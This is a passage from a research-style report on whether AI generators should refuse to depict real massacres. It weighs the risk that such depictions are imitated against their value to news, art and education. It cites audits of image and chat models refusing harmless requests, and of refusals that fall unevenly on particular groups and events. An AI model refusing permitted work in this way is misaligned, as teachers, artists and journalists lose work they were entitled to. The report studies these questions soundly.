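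Most generated depictions have small audiences, but the risk of imitation depends on how many of the viewers are susceptible. In an invented example, a television drama reaches 10 million viewers, of whom one in 100,000 is susceptible, and a fan video reaches 5,000, of whom one in 100 is. The drama reaches 100 susceptible people and the video reaches 50, although its audience is 2,000 times smaller. Those 50 have probably watched a lot of similar material, however, so one more video may have very little additional effect on them.

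Variation could also raise or lower the risk of imitation. People get tired of a film they have seen ten times, but a user can keep changing a generated scene whenever it becomes dull, which allows the frequent, vivid exposure that is dangerous according to script theory. Yet someone who watches 50 inconsistent versions of an attack might not remember any of them as a usable script. Generators also make mistakes. ADL noted that the videos varied in how well they matched the prompts, and an attacker who wants to copy a technique would learn more from the official investigation than from a scene with invented details.

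The effect of the viewer also being the author is the least certain. Directing a scene might make someone rehearse it more thoroughly, though the game experiments give this only slight support. Authorship also changes who is exposed. *13 Reasons Why* reached millions of teenagers who had not gone looking for a story about suicide, but a private depiction reaches only the person who asked for it. Because that person was already interested, the depiction is more likely to strengthen an interest in attacks than to create one. This difference mostly disappears once the author posts the video and a feed recommends it.

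Because authors have to make requests, companies also get a chance to notice them. OpenAI closed the British Columbia attacker's account months before the attack, but she opened a second one. Its reviewers had not judged the danger credible and imminent enough to tell the police. OpenAI says that under its new rules it would have referred the case to them. A person who watches an old documentary at home or runs a downloaded model on their own computer gives no such warning.

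Generative models most clearly increase the supply of attack depictions by lowering the cost of making them. A convincing re-enactment used to take actors, a location and money. Now a teenager can make one in minutes, and people who would never have finished an amateur film can make them too. But as more companies offer cheap video generation, a refusal by any one of them prevents fewer depictions.

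## Whether restricting portrayals reduces imitation

Restricting a harmful portrayal can fail to reduce the harm. Newsrooms may ignore the restriction, people may find the same material elsewhere, or the restriction may remove a harmless part of the portrayal. So the rise in suicides after detailed news reports doesn't show that asking journalists to leave out the details saves lives. To test that, researchers have to compare suicide rates before and after a restriction, ideally also tracking a place that had no restriction.

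### Guidelines for reporting suicide

Many countries have guidelines for journalists who report on suicide, and most are voluntary. The World Health Organization's current version has 14 recommendations, including leaving out the method, avoiding sensational headlines and saying where readers can get help. None of them rules out reporting on a suicide.

*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies from 11 countries. Fourteen measured the quality of reporting before and after new guidelines, and three counted suicides; two did both. In the table, a ratio above 1 means a larger share of articles followed the recommendation after the guidelines were introduced.

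| Recommendation | Studies | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Give accurate facts about suicide and its prevention | 13 | 1.56 (1.30 to 1.88) |
| Don't describe the method | 12 | 1.33 (1.15 to 1.53) |
| Don't reduce the death to a single cause | 10 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.33) |
| Say where to find help | 8 | 3.48 (0.92 to 13.10) |
| Don't use photographs, video, audio or social media links | 11 | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04) |
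| Don't give details of a suicide note | 6 | 0.96 (0.93 to 1.00) |

The first two results are the best supported. The third is doubtful because small studies with disappointing results appear to have gone unpublished. Reporting may also have improved for other reasons. One of the South Korean studies compared 2004 with 2013, and journalism changed a great deal in those years.

The result for pictures and video is the closest to what an image generator does, and it shows no change on average. Journalists may have found it easier to cut a sentence than a photograph. But if most articles already had no pictures, the ratio could not have risen much.

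The pooled rate ratio for suicides was 0.97 (0.84 to 1.11), which is consistent with anything from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. Results from the three studies, one from Austria and two from Canada, varied so much (I² = 98.6%) that their average is a poor guide to what other guidelines would do. The average also combines simple comparisons of suicide rates before and after the guidelines. The Austrian comparison covers 17 years before and 18 years after, and the period after the second Canadian guidelines included the COVID-19 pandemic.

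Even if guidelines succeed, their effect on suicides would be hard to detect this way. If half of all articles left out the method before the guidelines, a ratio of 1.33 means about two-thirds did so afterwards, so the share that described it fell by a third. If, for illustration, such articles caused 2% of a country's suicides, the guidelines would reduce suicides by about 0.7%, far too little for three studies to detect.

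#### Austria and the Vienna subway

The most encouraging evidence comes from Austria. Suicides in the Vienna subway had been rising since 1984, and newspapers covered them sensationally. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines and began a campaign to persuade journalists to follow them. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting*, report that suicides and attempts in the subway fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of that year, and stayed fairly low until their data ended in 1996.

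The review *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* reports 19 events in the first period and 3 in the second. If 22 events were divided at random between two equal periods, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. But campaigners usually step in when a problem is at its worst, and numbers at a peak tend to fall anyway. The best reply is that the numbers stayed low for years. However, the review also reports that a 1994 paper on the case found no significant association between clusters of suicides and media reports.

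The association had also asked newspapers to stop or minimise their reports of these suicides. The fall could therefore have come from less coverage rather than more careful coverage, and we can't tell which from this case. Another review, *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, found no other place where researchers had tested guidance for journalists in this way.

A fall in subway suicides would not mean that lives were saved if the same people died elsewhere. A later nationwide analysis estimated that the guidelines prevented 81 suicides a year, with an interval from 13 to 149. Suicides fell mainly where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers. This is harder to explain by a national trend, although the regions may have differed in other ways.

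#### Whether cooperation made the difference

Scotti Requena and colleagues think guidelines work better when journalists help to write and spread them. Australia's guidelines, which journalists helped to develop, improved reporting on points where other guidelines did not, such as caution over celebrity suicides. In Canada, where some journalists opposed the guidelines, the results were poorer. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and they had carried out several of the studies themselves. They had planned to test whether stronger efforts to spread the guidelines led to larger improvements, but too few studies had recorded those efforts reliably.

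A German experiment provides a partial test, because some newsrooms cooperated and others didn't. In 2019, Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr invited 63 newsrooms to online training, and 22 took part. *News for life* reports their analysis of 4,015 articles about suicide. After each of the two rounds of training, the number of articles across the German press that gave the method or location dropped by about half.

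But the newsrooms that declined the training also improved, and the analysis found no general difference between them and the ones that took part. Journalists without the training may have copied rivals who had it. The training may also have had little to do with the change. By the model's estimate, the number of such articles had more than doubled in the months before the first round, so part of the drop may have been a return to normal.

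Arendt and colleagues reported that trained newsrooms had fewer days with a sudden burst of harmful articles. These newsrooms accounted for 4 of 13 bursts before the training and 4 of 19 afterwards. The paper gives a p-value of 0.019 for the difference, but it comes from a test designed for matched pairs, and these data are not matched pairs. A standard test of whether the trained newsrooms' share changed gives a p-value of about 0.7.

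They also estimated, cautiously, that the training prevented 17 suicides in a year in the five states where local newsrooms took part. But the estimates for the two groups of states are too imprecise to show a difference between them. In a second analysis, the gap between the two groups widened by 32 suicides a month, or nearly 400 a year. A short training video can't plausibly explain a change that large, so the gap was probably widening for other reasons.

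### Withholding attackers' names and faces

The best-known restrictions on portraying attacks concern the attacker's identity. Tom and Caren Teves founded the campaign No Notoriety after a gunman killed their son in a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012. The campaign asks newsrooms to name an attacker only once per story and not to publish attackers' manifestos or self-serving statements and photographs, according to the Center for Journalism Ethics' *When coverage is what they want*. A similar campaign at Texas State University, Don't Name Them, asks reporters to focus on victims and the people who stop attacks.

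Lankford and Madfis, in *Don’t Name Them, Don’t Show Them, But Report Everything Else*, propose a stricter rule about identity. Newsrooms would never publish an attacker's name or likeness, even for past attacks, unless the police were still searching for the person. They could report everything else "in as much detail as desired", because the public and researchers need to know about motives and warning signs.

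Withholding attackers' names while describing their methods is almost the opposite of the suicide guidelines, which let journalists name the dead but ask them to leave out how the person died. The two approaches assume different causes of imitation. Withholding names removes the reward if attackers mainly want fame, but if some of them learn techniques from earlier attacks, a detailed account is just as useful to them without the name.

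Supporters of withholding attackers' names argue that some potential attackers would give up if they expected to remain unknown, and that others would lose a reason to kill as many people as possible. Lankford and Madfis compare this to sports broadcasters turning their cameras away from fans who run onto the field. This shows that broadcasters can agree not to show something, but the paper gives no figures on whether fewer fans now run onto the field.

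#### How far newsrooms comply

American newsrooms have become less likely to name mass shooters. Hrach, in *News media heeding call to limit naming perpetrators in mass shootings*, counted how often news articles named attackers in the week after mass shootings between 1999 and 2021. After adjusting for the number of deaths, he found that naming began to decline in 2012.

Compliance is still uneven. In 2024 the journalism professor Amanda Crawford found more than 4,000 news items naming a 14-year-old charged with a school shooting in Georgia a month earlier. One *Washington Post* investigation used his name nearly 100 times. After a gunman tried to storm a dinner for White House correspondents in April 2026, the American broadcaster NPR never named the suspect in one radio conversation but named him eight times in another story, according to its public editor in McBride (2026), *NPR's reporting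 on the writings of a would-be mass shooter*.

Counting stories also exaggerates how much a restriction reduces what people see. CJR's *What we learned from analyzing thousands of stories on the Christchurch shooting* examined 6,337 stories from five countries about the March 2019 attack on two New Zealand mosques. Fewer than 20% of the stories named the attacker, but 47% of the 98 stories that were each shared at least 50,000 times on Facebook did.

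More than 80% of stories left out the name, but if readers come across stories in proportion to how often people share them, only about half of what people read left it out. Someone who read five of the most-shared stories, picked at random, would have had about a 96% chance of seeing the name at least once.

This doesn't prove that readers prefer stories with the name. Large outlets such as the BBC and the *Daily Mail* named the attacker, and their stories spread widely anyway. The most shared story was a *New Zealand Herald* collection of victims' biographies, with almost 1.4 million shares.

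#### Whether fewer attacks follow

No study seems to have tested whether withholding names prevents attacks. Hrach says his own data can't show that it does. The closest evidence is Jetter and Walker's estimate of the effect of news coverage, which is doubtful and concerns the amount of coverage rather than names.

The raw trend does not support the campaigns' case. The Trace reports that 2019 and 2022 had the most mass killings on record in the United States, years after naming began to decline. But attacks might have risen further without that decline, and the earlier statistical power calculations showed that a modest effect would take decades to detect.

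Withholding names can also deter only people who notice it. A potential attacker who remembers the famous killers of the 1990s may still expect fame, even if newspapers stopped printing new names last year. Similarly, one company's refusal to generate heroic pictures would probably do little to change what potential attackers expect, because few of them would know about it.

### Removing recordings and scenes

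The Christchurch attacker broadcast his attack live on Facebook, and the company tried to remove every copy. According to figures quoted in Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook’s New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting*, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload in the first 24 hours and deleted about 300,000 more after users had posted them. It therefore stopped about 80% of the copies it found before anyone could watch them on its services, but these figures don't include the copies it missed.

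New Zealand banned the Christchurch attacker's video within a week and his manifesto a few days later. Its Classification Office has since gained the power to ban material urgently, which it used after the 2022 Buffalo attack. Officials can also order websites to take material down. The video ban did not stop news organisations from covering the attack, and they can still use some excerpts, though clips that show violence or promote terrorism may be illegal.

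Megan Squire, in *Digital Threat Report*, tracked copies of the Christchurch video and of videos by attackers in Buffalo and in Halle, Germany, on more than 20 platforms. She found at least 15,000 copies in five years. More than 12,000 of them were of the Christchurch video and were posted within a day of that attack. Posting therefore fell steeply after that day, but public interest in the news fell too, and nobody has measured how much of the decline removal caused.

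Dozens of copies were still easy to find years later. Some platforms removed them when Squire reported them, but the video site Vimeo deleted six and had ten more a few months later. X told her that 13 videos she had reported broke none of its rules, then removed 12 of them after she asked for comment. Her software did not cover Telegram or the forums where such videos last longest, so she probably undercounted the copies a determined person could find.

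#### What later attackers could still see

Squire lists attacks in Poway, El Paso, Bærum in Norway, Halle and Buffalo as inspired by Christchurch. The first four came within seven months of Christchurch, while platforms were removing the video, and Buffalo came three years after it. The attackers in Bærum, Halle and Buffalo also broadcast their attacks, and the one in Poway tried to. Removing the video did not keep the Christchurch attack from reaching people inclined to copy it.

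That is weaker evidence against removal than it may seem. Squire does not report how any of these attackers obtained the video, and some may have watched it before the platforms removed it. They could also have drawn on the manifesto or on news reports. We also can't infer from these five cases how many more attackers would have been inspired without the removals.

#### The scene Netflix cut

In July 2019, more than two years after the first season of *13 Reasons Why* was released, Netflix removed the scene of the main character's death but kept the rest of the story. The change came far too late to be a good test of a narrow restriction. Most of the original audience had already seen the scene, and the rise in girls' hospital visits that Felton found had ended by the summer of 2017.

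No study seems to have measured the cut's effect. Till and Niederkrotenthaler's experiment with a censored film can't answer the question, because none of its participants were suicidal. Removing the scene before release might still have protected vulnerable viewers.

### From restricting news to refusing requests

The suicide guidelines change how journalists cover a death but still allow them to cover it. A generative model would follow the same principle if it showed the aftermath of an attack but left out how the attacker carried it out. Almost none of this research has tested the effect of refusing every depiction of a real attack. Vienna is the nearest case, because newspapers there may simply have covered suicides less.

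A developer can enforce its rules more consistently than a press association can, because it doesn't have to persuade thousands of journalists. It can also change its own product within days. The German and Canadian results suggest that guidelines often fail because journalists aren't persuaded to follow them, a problem that refusal by the model avoids.

But people are probably much more likely to look elsewhere after a model refuses a request than after a newspaper omits a detail, especially while archives and other models remain available. Most newspaper readers are not looking for the method of a suicide, and few will search for it if an article leaves it out. Someone who asks a model for a massacre scene already wants the material that a refusal withholds.

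Refusal might still protect people who would have come across the result in a feed, since they would not go looking for a replacement. But it protects them only if the person who made the request loses interest, rather than using another generator and posting the scene anyway.

How much substitution matters also depends on what attracts imitators. Lankford and Madfis accept that attackers' names will leak onto blogs and forums, but argue that this won't satisfy people who want to be famous everywhere. If they are right, a restriction on fame can still work despite a lot of leakage. The same leakage would defeat a restriction on material for private study, because an admirer needs only one copy.

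The methods used against the Christchurch video would not work well on generated scenes. Platforms remove known recordings by comparing each upload with a digital fingerprint of the original, and Squire's software could match clips as short as one second. A newly generated scene has no original to match. Squire found re-creations of attacks inside games such as *Roblox*, which her software could recognise because their makers had added the real audio. Without that audio, a platform would have to judge what each scene depicted. Refusal at the generator is therefore more valuable, because platforms are less likely to catch a generated scene once it is online.

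No study has yet measured how often users who are refused a depiction get an equivalent one elsewhere. A company can see whether they rephrase the request on its own service, but not whether they leave for a rival. Researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to have their browsing recorded, give them a harmless task that some generators refuse at random, and count how many finish it with another tool. The result would be an estimate for ordinary users, since committed admirers of attackers would probably try harder and few of them would volunteer.

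## What refusal costs news, art and education

Legitimate users can find substitutes too. If a generator refuses a teacher's request and the teacher then finds a photograph that suits the lesson just as well, the refusal has cost a few minutes. So the cost of refusal has the same form as the number of attacks it prevents:

value lost = L × (1 − t) × v

Here L is the number of legitimate requests that generators refuse, t is the share of them for which the user finds something equivalent, and v is what an average output would have been worth. When good footage is easy to find, refusal does little harm to legitimate users but also prevents little imitation. Admirers of an attacker may be more persistent than teachers, though. An admirer might spend an evening trying five generators, while a teacher with a lesson the next morning might give up after one, in which case refusal would stop more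 teachers than admirers.

Researchers have estimated refusal rates for requests that resemble depictions of real attacks, but not for the depictions themselves. No study seems to have measured t or v.

### How often generators refuse harmless requests

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful audit of image generators. The researchers used a language model to write 4,600 requests that sound harmful but aren't, and a set of harmful counterparts, then tried samples of both on four image models. They tested one of the models, OpenAI's DALL-E 3, through both ChatGPT and the developer interface (API). These are the results for violence, from about 200 requests of each kind, or 100 for ChatGPT.

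| System | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| DALL-E 3 (API) | 15% | 53.5% |
| Imagen 3 | 32.5% | 60% |
| DALL-E 3 (ChatGPT) | 34% | 69% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 86.5% | 97% |

Stable Diffusion accepted nearly everything and FLUX, on its strictest setting, refused nearly everything, so neither distinguished well between harmful and harmless requests. DALL-E 3 refused more than twice as many harmless requests through ChatGPT as through the API. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied stricter filters for the general public. If so, a media company using the API in its own software would have had fewer harmless requests refused than a teacher using ChatGPT.

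These rates are higher than most users would have met, because the researchers asked for exaggerated language in the violent requests and kept only those that another model tended to refuse. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. But a request to depict a real massacre is also borderline, and errors on such requests add up quickly when most of the people making them mean no harm. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 such requests are harmful. At the rates for DALL-E 3's API, the filters would stop about 54 of the harmful requests and 135 of the harmless ones, so seven in ten refusals would be mistakes.

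Softening the wording of a request doesn't solve the problem. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless requests about illegal activities, Imagen 3's refusals fell from 48% to 2%, but only 44% of the rewritten requests kept their original meaning. A change of meaning might be tolerable in a fantasy scene, but it can make a picture of a real event false.

Newer models still differ widely in how often they refuse requests. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, against 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. The refused requests included a neutral one about Bangladesh's social environment toward women. The test didn't cover attacks, and a low refusal rate on it doesn't show that a model stops harmful requests. But since Google's rate was about 70 times OpenAI's, an image generator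 evidently doesn't have to over-refuse as often as Google's did.

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models that read pictures as well as text, using 1,319 harmless written requests. Attaching a blank image raised refusals from 4.5% to 15.6% for one model, from 5.8% to 23% for another and from 40% to 74.1% for a third. A photograph had about the same effect. Refusals of harmful requests rose too, so the models had become more likely to refuse in general. All three are fairly small open-weight models, and the large commercial ones may behave differently. Still, an editor who uploads a picture of a street and asks about a shooting there could get a refusal that has nothing to do with what the picture shows.

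None of these audits has a category for historical violence, so nobody can say how often a history teacher's request fails.

### News and human rights work

One good reason to depict a real attack in detail is to find out whether the victims could have escaped. In February 2020 a gunman killed nine people in the German city of Hanau, some of them in a bar whose emergency exit was reportedly locked. Forensic Architecture, a London research agency, built a digital model of the bar from security footage for a group of survivors and bereaved families. The agency concluded that people inside would have had time to escape if the exit had been open.

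An image generator would be a poor tool for that job, however, because the investigators needed evidence for where each person stood, and a generator fills in whatever the user leaves out. A refusal to make lifelike pictures would have hardly affected them, but one that covered every kind of depiction could have hindered them a lot. A chat model can help to write a timeline, sort witness statements or program a three-dimensional model, and each of those might count as depicting the attack.

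Many newsrooms have also decided that they don't want generated pictures of real events. In 2023 the Associated Press published standards that forbid its journalists to use generative AI to add or remove anything in a photograph or recording. The agency will use a generated picture, with a label, when the picture is itself the subject of a story. A newsroom with such a rule loses little when a generator refuses to show a massacre. The editor in this report's opening example, who wants a reconstruction, would more likely commission a diagram.

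In 2023 Amnesty International posted AI-generated pictures of police violence during Colombia's 2021 protests. It labelled the pictures and said it had used AI to protect protesters from retaliation. Photojournalists objected that real photographs existed and that fakes would make people doubt the real ones. Amnesty withdrew the pictures, saying it didn't want the argument to distract from the victims.

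Amnesty had a good reason to hide faces, but it didn't need invented scenes to do so. *Welcome to Chechnya*, a 2020 documentary about the persecution of gay people, used machine learning to put volunteers' faces over those of people in danger. The film kept the real footage and told viewers about the alteration. A developer that refused every depiction of real violence might block this protection too.

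A generated picture can also spread where photographs don't. In May 2024, after an Israeli air strike killed dozens of people in a camp for displaced Palestinians in Rafah, Instagram users shared a generated image of rows of tents more than 40 million times. Defenders said it got past filters that hid real pictures of the dead, while critics said it was popular because it showed no dead. Both may be right, and the value of the image is in doubt because it drew attention to a real event but conveyed almost nothing about it.

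### Films, novels and other art

Artists have depicted recent massacres with and without the support of those who lived through them. Erik Poppe's film *Utøya: July 22* (2018) depicts the 2011 attack on a Norwegian youth camp. Poppe based his invented characters on survivors' accounts and filmed the attack in a single take, showing the attacker only in glimpses. Survivors advised Poppe, who said he wanted to turn attention from the attacker to the victims. Some Norwegians thought the film came too soon. Wally Lamb's novel *The Hour I First Believed* (2008) places invented characters at Columbine High School and uses the real victims' names.

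Other projects met strong opposition. In 2021 film-makers announced *They Are Us*, about the New Zealand prime minister's response to the Christchurch attack. Tens of thousands of people signed a Muslim youth group's petition to stop the film, partly because the story centred on a politician instead of the victims. One producer resigned. The same year, some survivors of the 1996 Port Arthur massacre in Australia objected to *Nitram*, although the film neither names the attacker nor shows the killings.

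All of these works used ordinary cameras, actors or prose, so they show that depictions of real attacks can have value, but not that artists need a generator to make them. In 2024 the Archival Producers Alliance, a group of people who find historical material for documentaries, published guidelines on generated material. The group stressed the value of original sources and asked film-makers to tell audiences when they have used generated material. Such guidelines still allow a generated scene of an event that nobody filmed, provided viewers know it is generated.

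#### Artists who met the filters

The best evidence of how refusal affects artists comes from *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025), a five-week study in which 13 queer artists had free use of DALL-E 3 and GPT-4 and met the researchers every week. DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of their 2,092 requests, or 19%. That figure could overstate how much refusal hinders an artist at work, because many participants were trying to break the models and about three-quarters of the attempts were requests submitted more than once. It could also understate the problem, since people stop asking for things they expect a model to refuse.

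Most of the complaints concerned sex and the body, but some bear on violence. One artist struggled to get pictures of police arresting protesters. That would be a serious gap in any work about real massacres, since soldiers and police have carried out many of them. Another artist asked for a tornado and got an image that also included butterflies. "You really are not letting me just like have destruction," the artist said. Because the model returned an image instead of refusing, an audit that counts missing images would record this as a success.

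An earlier audit, which involved no artists, found similar problems. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) tried 161 requests on five image models, 43 of them about artistic expression, including nudes. The models blocked 24% of the 805 attempts. They blocked some requests for people with severe acne or obesity, although published rules gave users little reason to expect this. All the requests touched on stigma, so the 24% rate doesn't show how often the models block ordinary requests. But all five companies whose rules the paper compared banned "shocking" content, and a painting of a massacre arguably fails if it doesn't shock anyone.

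The threat of losing an account can matter more than one refusal. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) describes asking DALL-E 2 in 2022 for a crucified pope in the style of the painter Francis Bacon. Grimm received a warning that further violations could lead to suspension, but it didn't identify the rule the request had broken. This is one user's report about an old model, but Riccio and colleagues also found Midjourney hard to study because repeated flagged requests risked a ban. An artist who uses an account for paid work has more to lose from a ban than a researcher.

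#### The cost of hiding a film

Suppression can do harm that nobody notices at the time, because people don't know what they were kept from learning. Durante (2022) argues this in *The Historical Significance of Titicut Follies in Psychiatric Treatment*, using the history of Frederick Wiseman's documentary, which showed staff mocking and force-feeding patients at a Massachusetts hospital for the criminally insane. The state's courts banned public screenings in the 1960s, mainly to protect the patients' privacy, and lifted the ban only in 1991. Durante says the ban delayed reform, and notes that five patients died at the hospital in 1987.

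The argument is plausible but weaker than it looks. Nobody knows whether a public release would have prevented those deaths. Mental health professionals could watch the film in the 1980s, and Durante acknowledges that this led to no calls for change at the hospital. The film was also powerful because it was real. A generated scene of the same abuse would have proved nothing, so refusing to generate it would not have hidden any evidence.

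### Teaching and emergency training

People already use chatbots to learn about mass killing. *The Mnemonic Paradox* (Makhortykh, 2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of 1,000 people per country, 18.6% of Americans and 12.7% of Germans said they had used one to learn about the Holocaust. Written accounts are depictions too, so a broad rule against depicting real attacks could keep many ordinary learners from using chatbots to study the massacres of the twentieth century.

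The value of those answers is less certain. In *High-Risk Memories?*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) report putting 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to three chatbots, in English, Ukrainian and Russian, in September 2023. Even in the best combination of chatbot and language, only about half of the answers agreed fully with the historians' version, and safeguards blocked some answers. The chatbots usually got Babyn Yar right but did worse on less famous massacres. Models have improved a great deal since then, but v can still be negative. A student who gets a refusal and goes to a museum's website may end up better informed than one who gets a fluent but wrong answer.

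That student may also turn to a worse source. *Shall androids dream of genocides?* (2023) warned that a ban on questions about atrocities would be hard to make complete and could push people towards models on the fringes of the internet. The risk is greatest for little-known massacres, because a search turns up few good pages about them alongside the bad ones.

The educational case for generated pictures and video rests mostly on potential benefits. Makhortykh mentions *Pedanterie – the Auschwitz Laundry*, a project at a German film university, as a good use of generated historical material. He also suggests that avatars of survivors or chatbots with reliable sources could help pupils.

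Refusing to depict real attacks would do little harm to the training of emergency staff. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a Swiss defence study, lists training and simulation among the uses of generated images, and paramedics or police could presumably use them in much the same way. But an exercise works just as well with an invented attack in an invented school, and trainers may prefer one because no participant can recall how it ended. For lessons from a real attack, they need the official inquiry, not a generated picture. A refusal that covered every scene of a shooting would hamper training much more.

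### What footage, actors and illustration can replace

Reporters, directors and teachers managed without generative models until a few years ago, which suggests that refusal can't hinder them much. This is mostly true for a famous recent attack, because news photographs, court exhibits and interviews with survivors are available and have an authority that a generated scene lacks.

The argument that existing records can replace generated images is less convincing for events that nobody filmed or whose perpetrators destroyed the evidence. An illustrator can still draw them, and few people will mistake a drawing for a record. But illustrators and actors cost money. Meier points out that a generated picture needs no photographic equipment, staged scene or skilled photographer. A studio can pay for all of these and a student director usually can't, so refusal most affects the people with the least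 money. A village association that wants to commemorate a massacre in its own past has the same problem.

An invented scene can also be kinder than real footage, which may show an actual person's death and is sometimes illegal to share. A director who wants viewers to understand what hiding from a gunman was like, without making anyone's last moments public, has good reason to invent the scene. Poppe did this with actors. Using a generator would have been cheaper, but the result would perhaps have been worse.

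### Whose suffering generators show

Refusal is harder to defend when it applies to some events and not others. For *Generic visuality of war?* (2025), Makhortykh and Bareikytė asked two image generators in March 2024 for pictures of 41 Ukrainian towns and cities being attacked, occupied or liberated by either Russia or NATO. The American generator Midjourney accepted every request. Kandinsky, from a Russian state-controlled bank, blocked 49% of them, including every request for a picture of Russia attacking. But it produced some pictures of NATO attacks, which never happened.

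That looks like political censorship, though it was inconsistent, since Kandinsky also blocked some requests about Russian "liberation" that matched the Kremlin's language. It shows how a neutrally worded rule against violent pictures can hide one side's violence.

Midjourney's perfect acceptance rate was also misleading, because some of its pictures would have been worse than a refusal for teaching about the war. When asked for cities that Russia had destroyed and occupied, such as Mariupol, Midjourney tended to show handsome, undamaged streets with Orthodox churches. Neither generator showed many people, and neither produced graphic pictures of the dead or wounded.

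Text models also treat groups unequally. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) took 800 hostile requests and changed only which of 41 groups they targeted. The models refused most often when the targets were Jewish, Muslim, Mexican or transgender people, and least often when they were groups such as men, Americans and the French.

These were requests for insults, so the study doesn't show that models refuse to depict attacks on the same groups. But if filters react to a group's name, a massacre at a synagogue could be harder to depict than one at a shopping centre, and the people most often targeted would find their own history the hardest to show. The Anti-Defamation League's test gives some reason to doubt this, as three of its four generators accepted a scene outside a mosque that referred to Christchurch. A rule against real attacks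 might have the opposite bias. A model will recognise Columbine but may take a village massacre in Ukraine for fiction, so the rule would protect the dignity of famous victims but not of lesser-known ones.

### Truth and dignity

Some institutions would welcome fewer generated pictures of atrocities, for reasons unrelated to imitation. In 2025 a Facebook post showed a curly-haired girl on a tricycle and said she had died in Auschwitz at 13, but no such victim existed. According to CP24's *Incredibly offensive Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025), people, often based in South Asia, make such posts for money and target the emotions of Western readers.

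Other posts attach invented faces to real people. The Jerusalem Post reported that one Facebook page took names and biographical facts from the Auschwitz Museum's posts and added generated portraits, which the museum called "aestheticized distortion". Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* reported that when the museum complained, Meta replied that the posts broke none of its rules. Summers, in *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, found posts that passed off generated images as historical photographs of survivors.

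The Auschwitz Memorial objects partly on the victims' behalf. It said of a generated photograph of a violinist in the camp that such fabrication "disrespects victims and harasses their memory", according to EBU Spotlight's *Auschwitz Memorial steps in over viral AI photo of violinist*. *AI-Generated Holocaust Images Cause Distress and Distort History on Social Media* (2025), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, describes a BBC investigation that found distress among survivors and families. German memorials also warned in a January 2026 open letter that invented scenes feed mistrust of authentic documents, as CTV News' *Alarm in Germany over AI Holocaust imagery* reported. Some 40 memorials, archives and museums signed the letter, according to Amateur Photographer's *Historians alarmed by fake AI Holocaust photos on Facebook*.

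These are good reasons, and they would hold even if no depiction had ever inspired an attack. But they don't by themselves justify making generators refuse, and the memorials don't ask developers to do that. The five demands in their letter, in the English version on Arolsen Archives' *Consistent action against AI-generated Holocaust distortions on social media platforms*, all concern social media companies. The memorials want these companies to work with experts on detection, act before users complain, let users report false history, stop paying the accounts responsible, and label all generated content or remove it.

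A refusal to depict atrocities would also miss much of what the memorials object to. Possin (2026), in *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, examined 100 generated posts about concentration camps, most of them collected with the Neuengamme camp near Hamburg in mind. The most common stories were hopeful or heroic ones about liberation and solidarity. A filter for violence would not catch an image of a soldier embracing a freed prisoner. Facebook had labelled only 34% of the posts as AI-generated, and only 16% of the videos. These shares are rough, because Possin warns in *Ergebnisbericht zu AI Slop* that the way the posts were chosen may have skewed the sample. The harm comes from presenting an invented scene as history, which a private sketch for a film script does not do.

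Bereaved families don't all agree either. Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him at his school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. In 2024 his parents helped launch a campaign that used AI recreations of the voices of people killed with guns, including Joaquin's, in calls telling members of Congress how they had died. The next year the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an AI version of Joaquin that his parents had made. Many viewers thought it was wrong to put words in a dead boy's mouth, but his parents wanted him to be heard.

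## Rules a developer could adopt

A developer has to turn this evidence into rules that a model or filter can apply to one request at a time. The large companies already have rules on violence, but few of these mention real attacks. Laws on such depictions differ greatly between countries.

### Existing company rules

Companies publish usage policies that cover what people may do with a product, and people who break them can lose their accounts. Some companies also publish instructions for how their models should respond.

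Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, once came close to banning depictions of real attacks outright. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited "violent or gory content that is inspired by real acts of violence" and made no exception for news, art or education. Taken literally, the policy ruled out a novel with a bloody scene based on a real massacre.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* no longer contains that line. The current version, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, instead bans promoting, trivialising or glorifying graphic violence, and celebrating people's suffering. It still has no stated exception for news or art, but one is less necessary because a historian can describe a massacre in detail without glorifying it.

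OpenAI has separate rules for gore and for support of violent extremism. Its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, forbids extreme gore in text, sound or pictures, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar contexts (OpenAI, 2025). A stricter rule, which users and outside developers cannot override, forbids content that praises, endorses or aids "extremist agendas that promote violence". The model may still discuss such agendas factually or critically, and may quote propaganda in a lesson if it explains what is wrong with the propaganda.

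OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to either rule in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates, though the December update required models to refuse immersive violent role play with teenagers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are less specific. They ban using the company's services for "terrorism or violence" but leave open whether that includes depictions.

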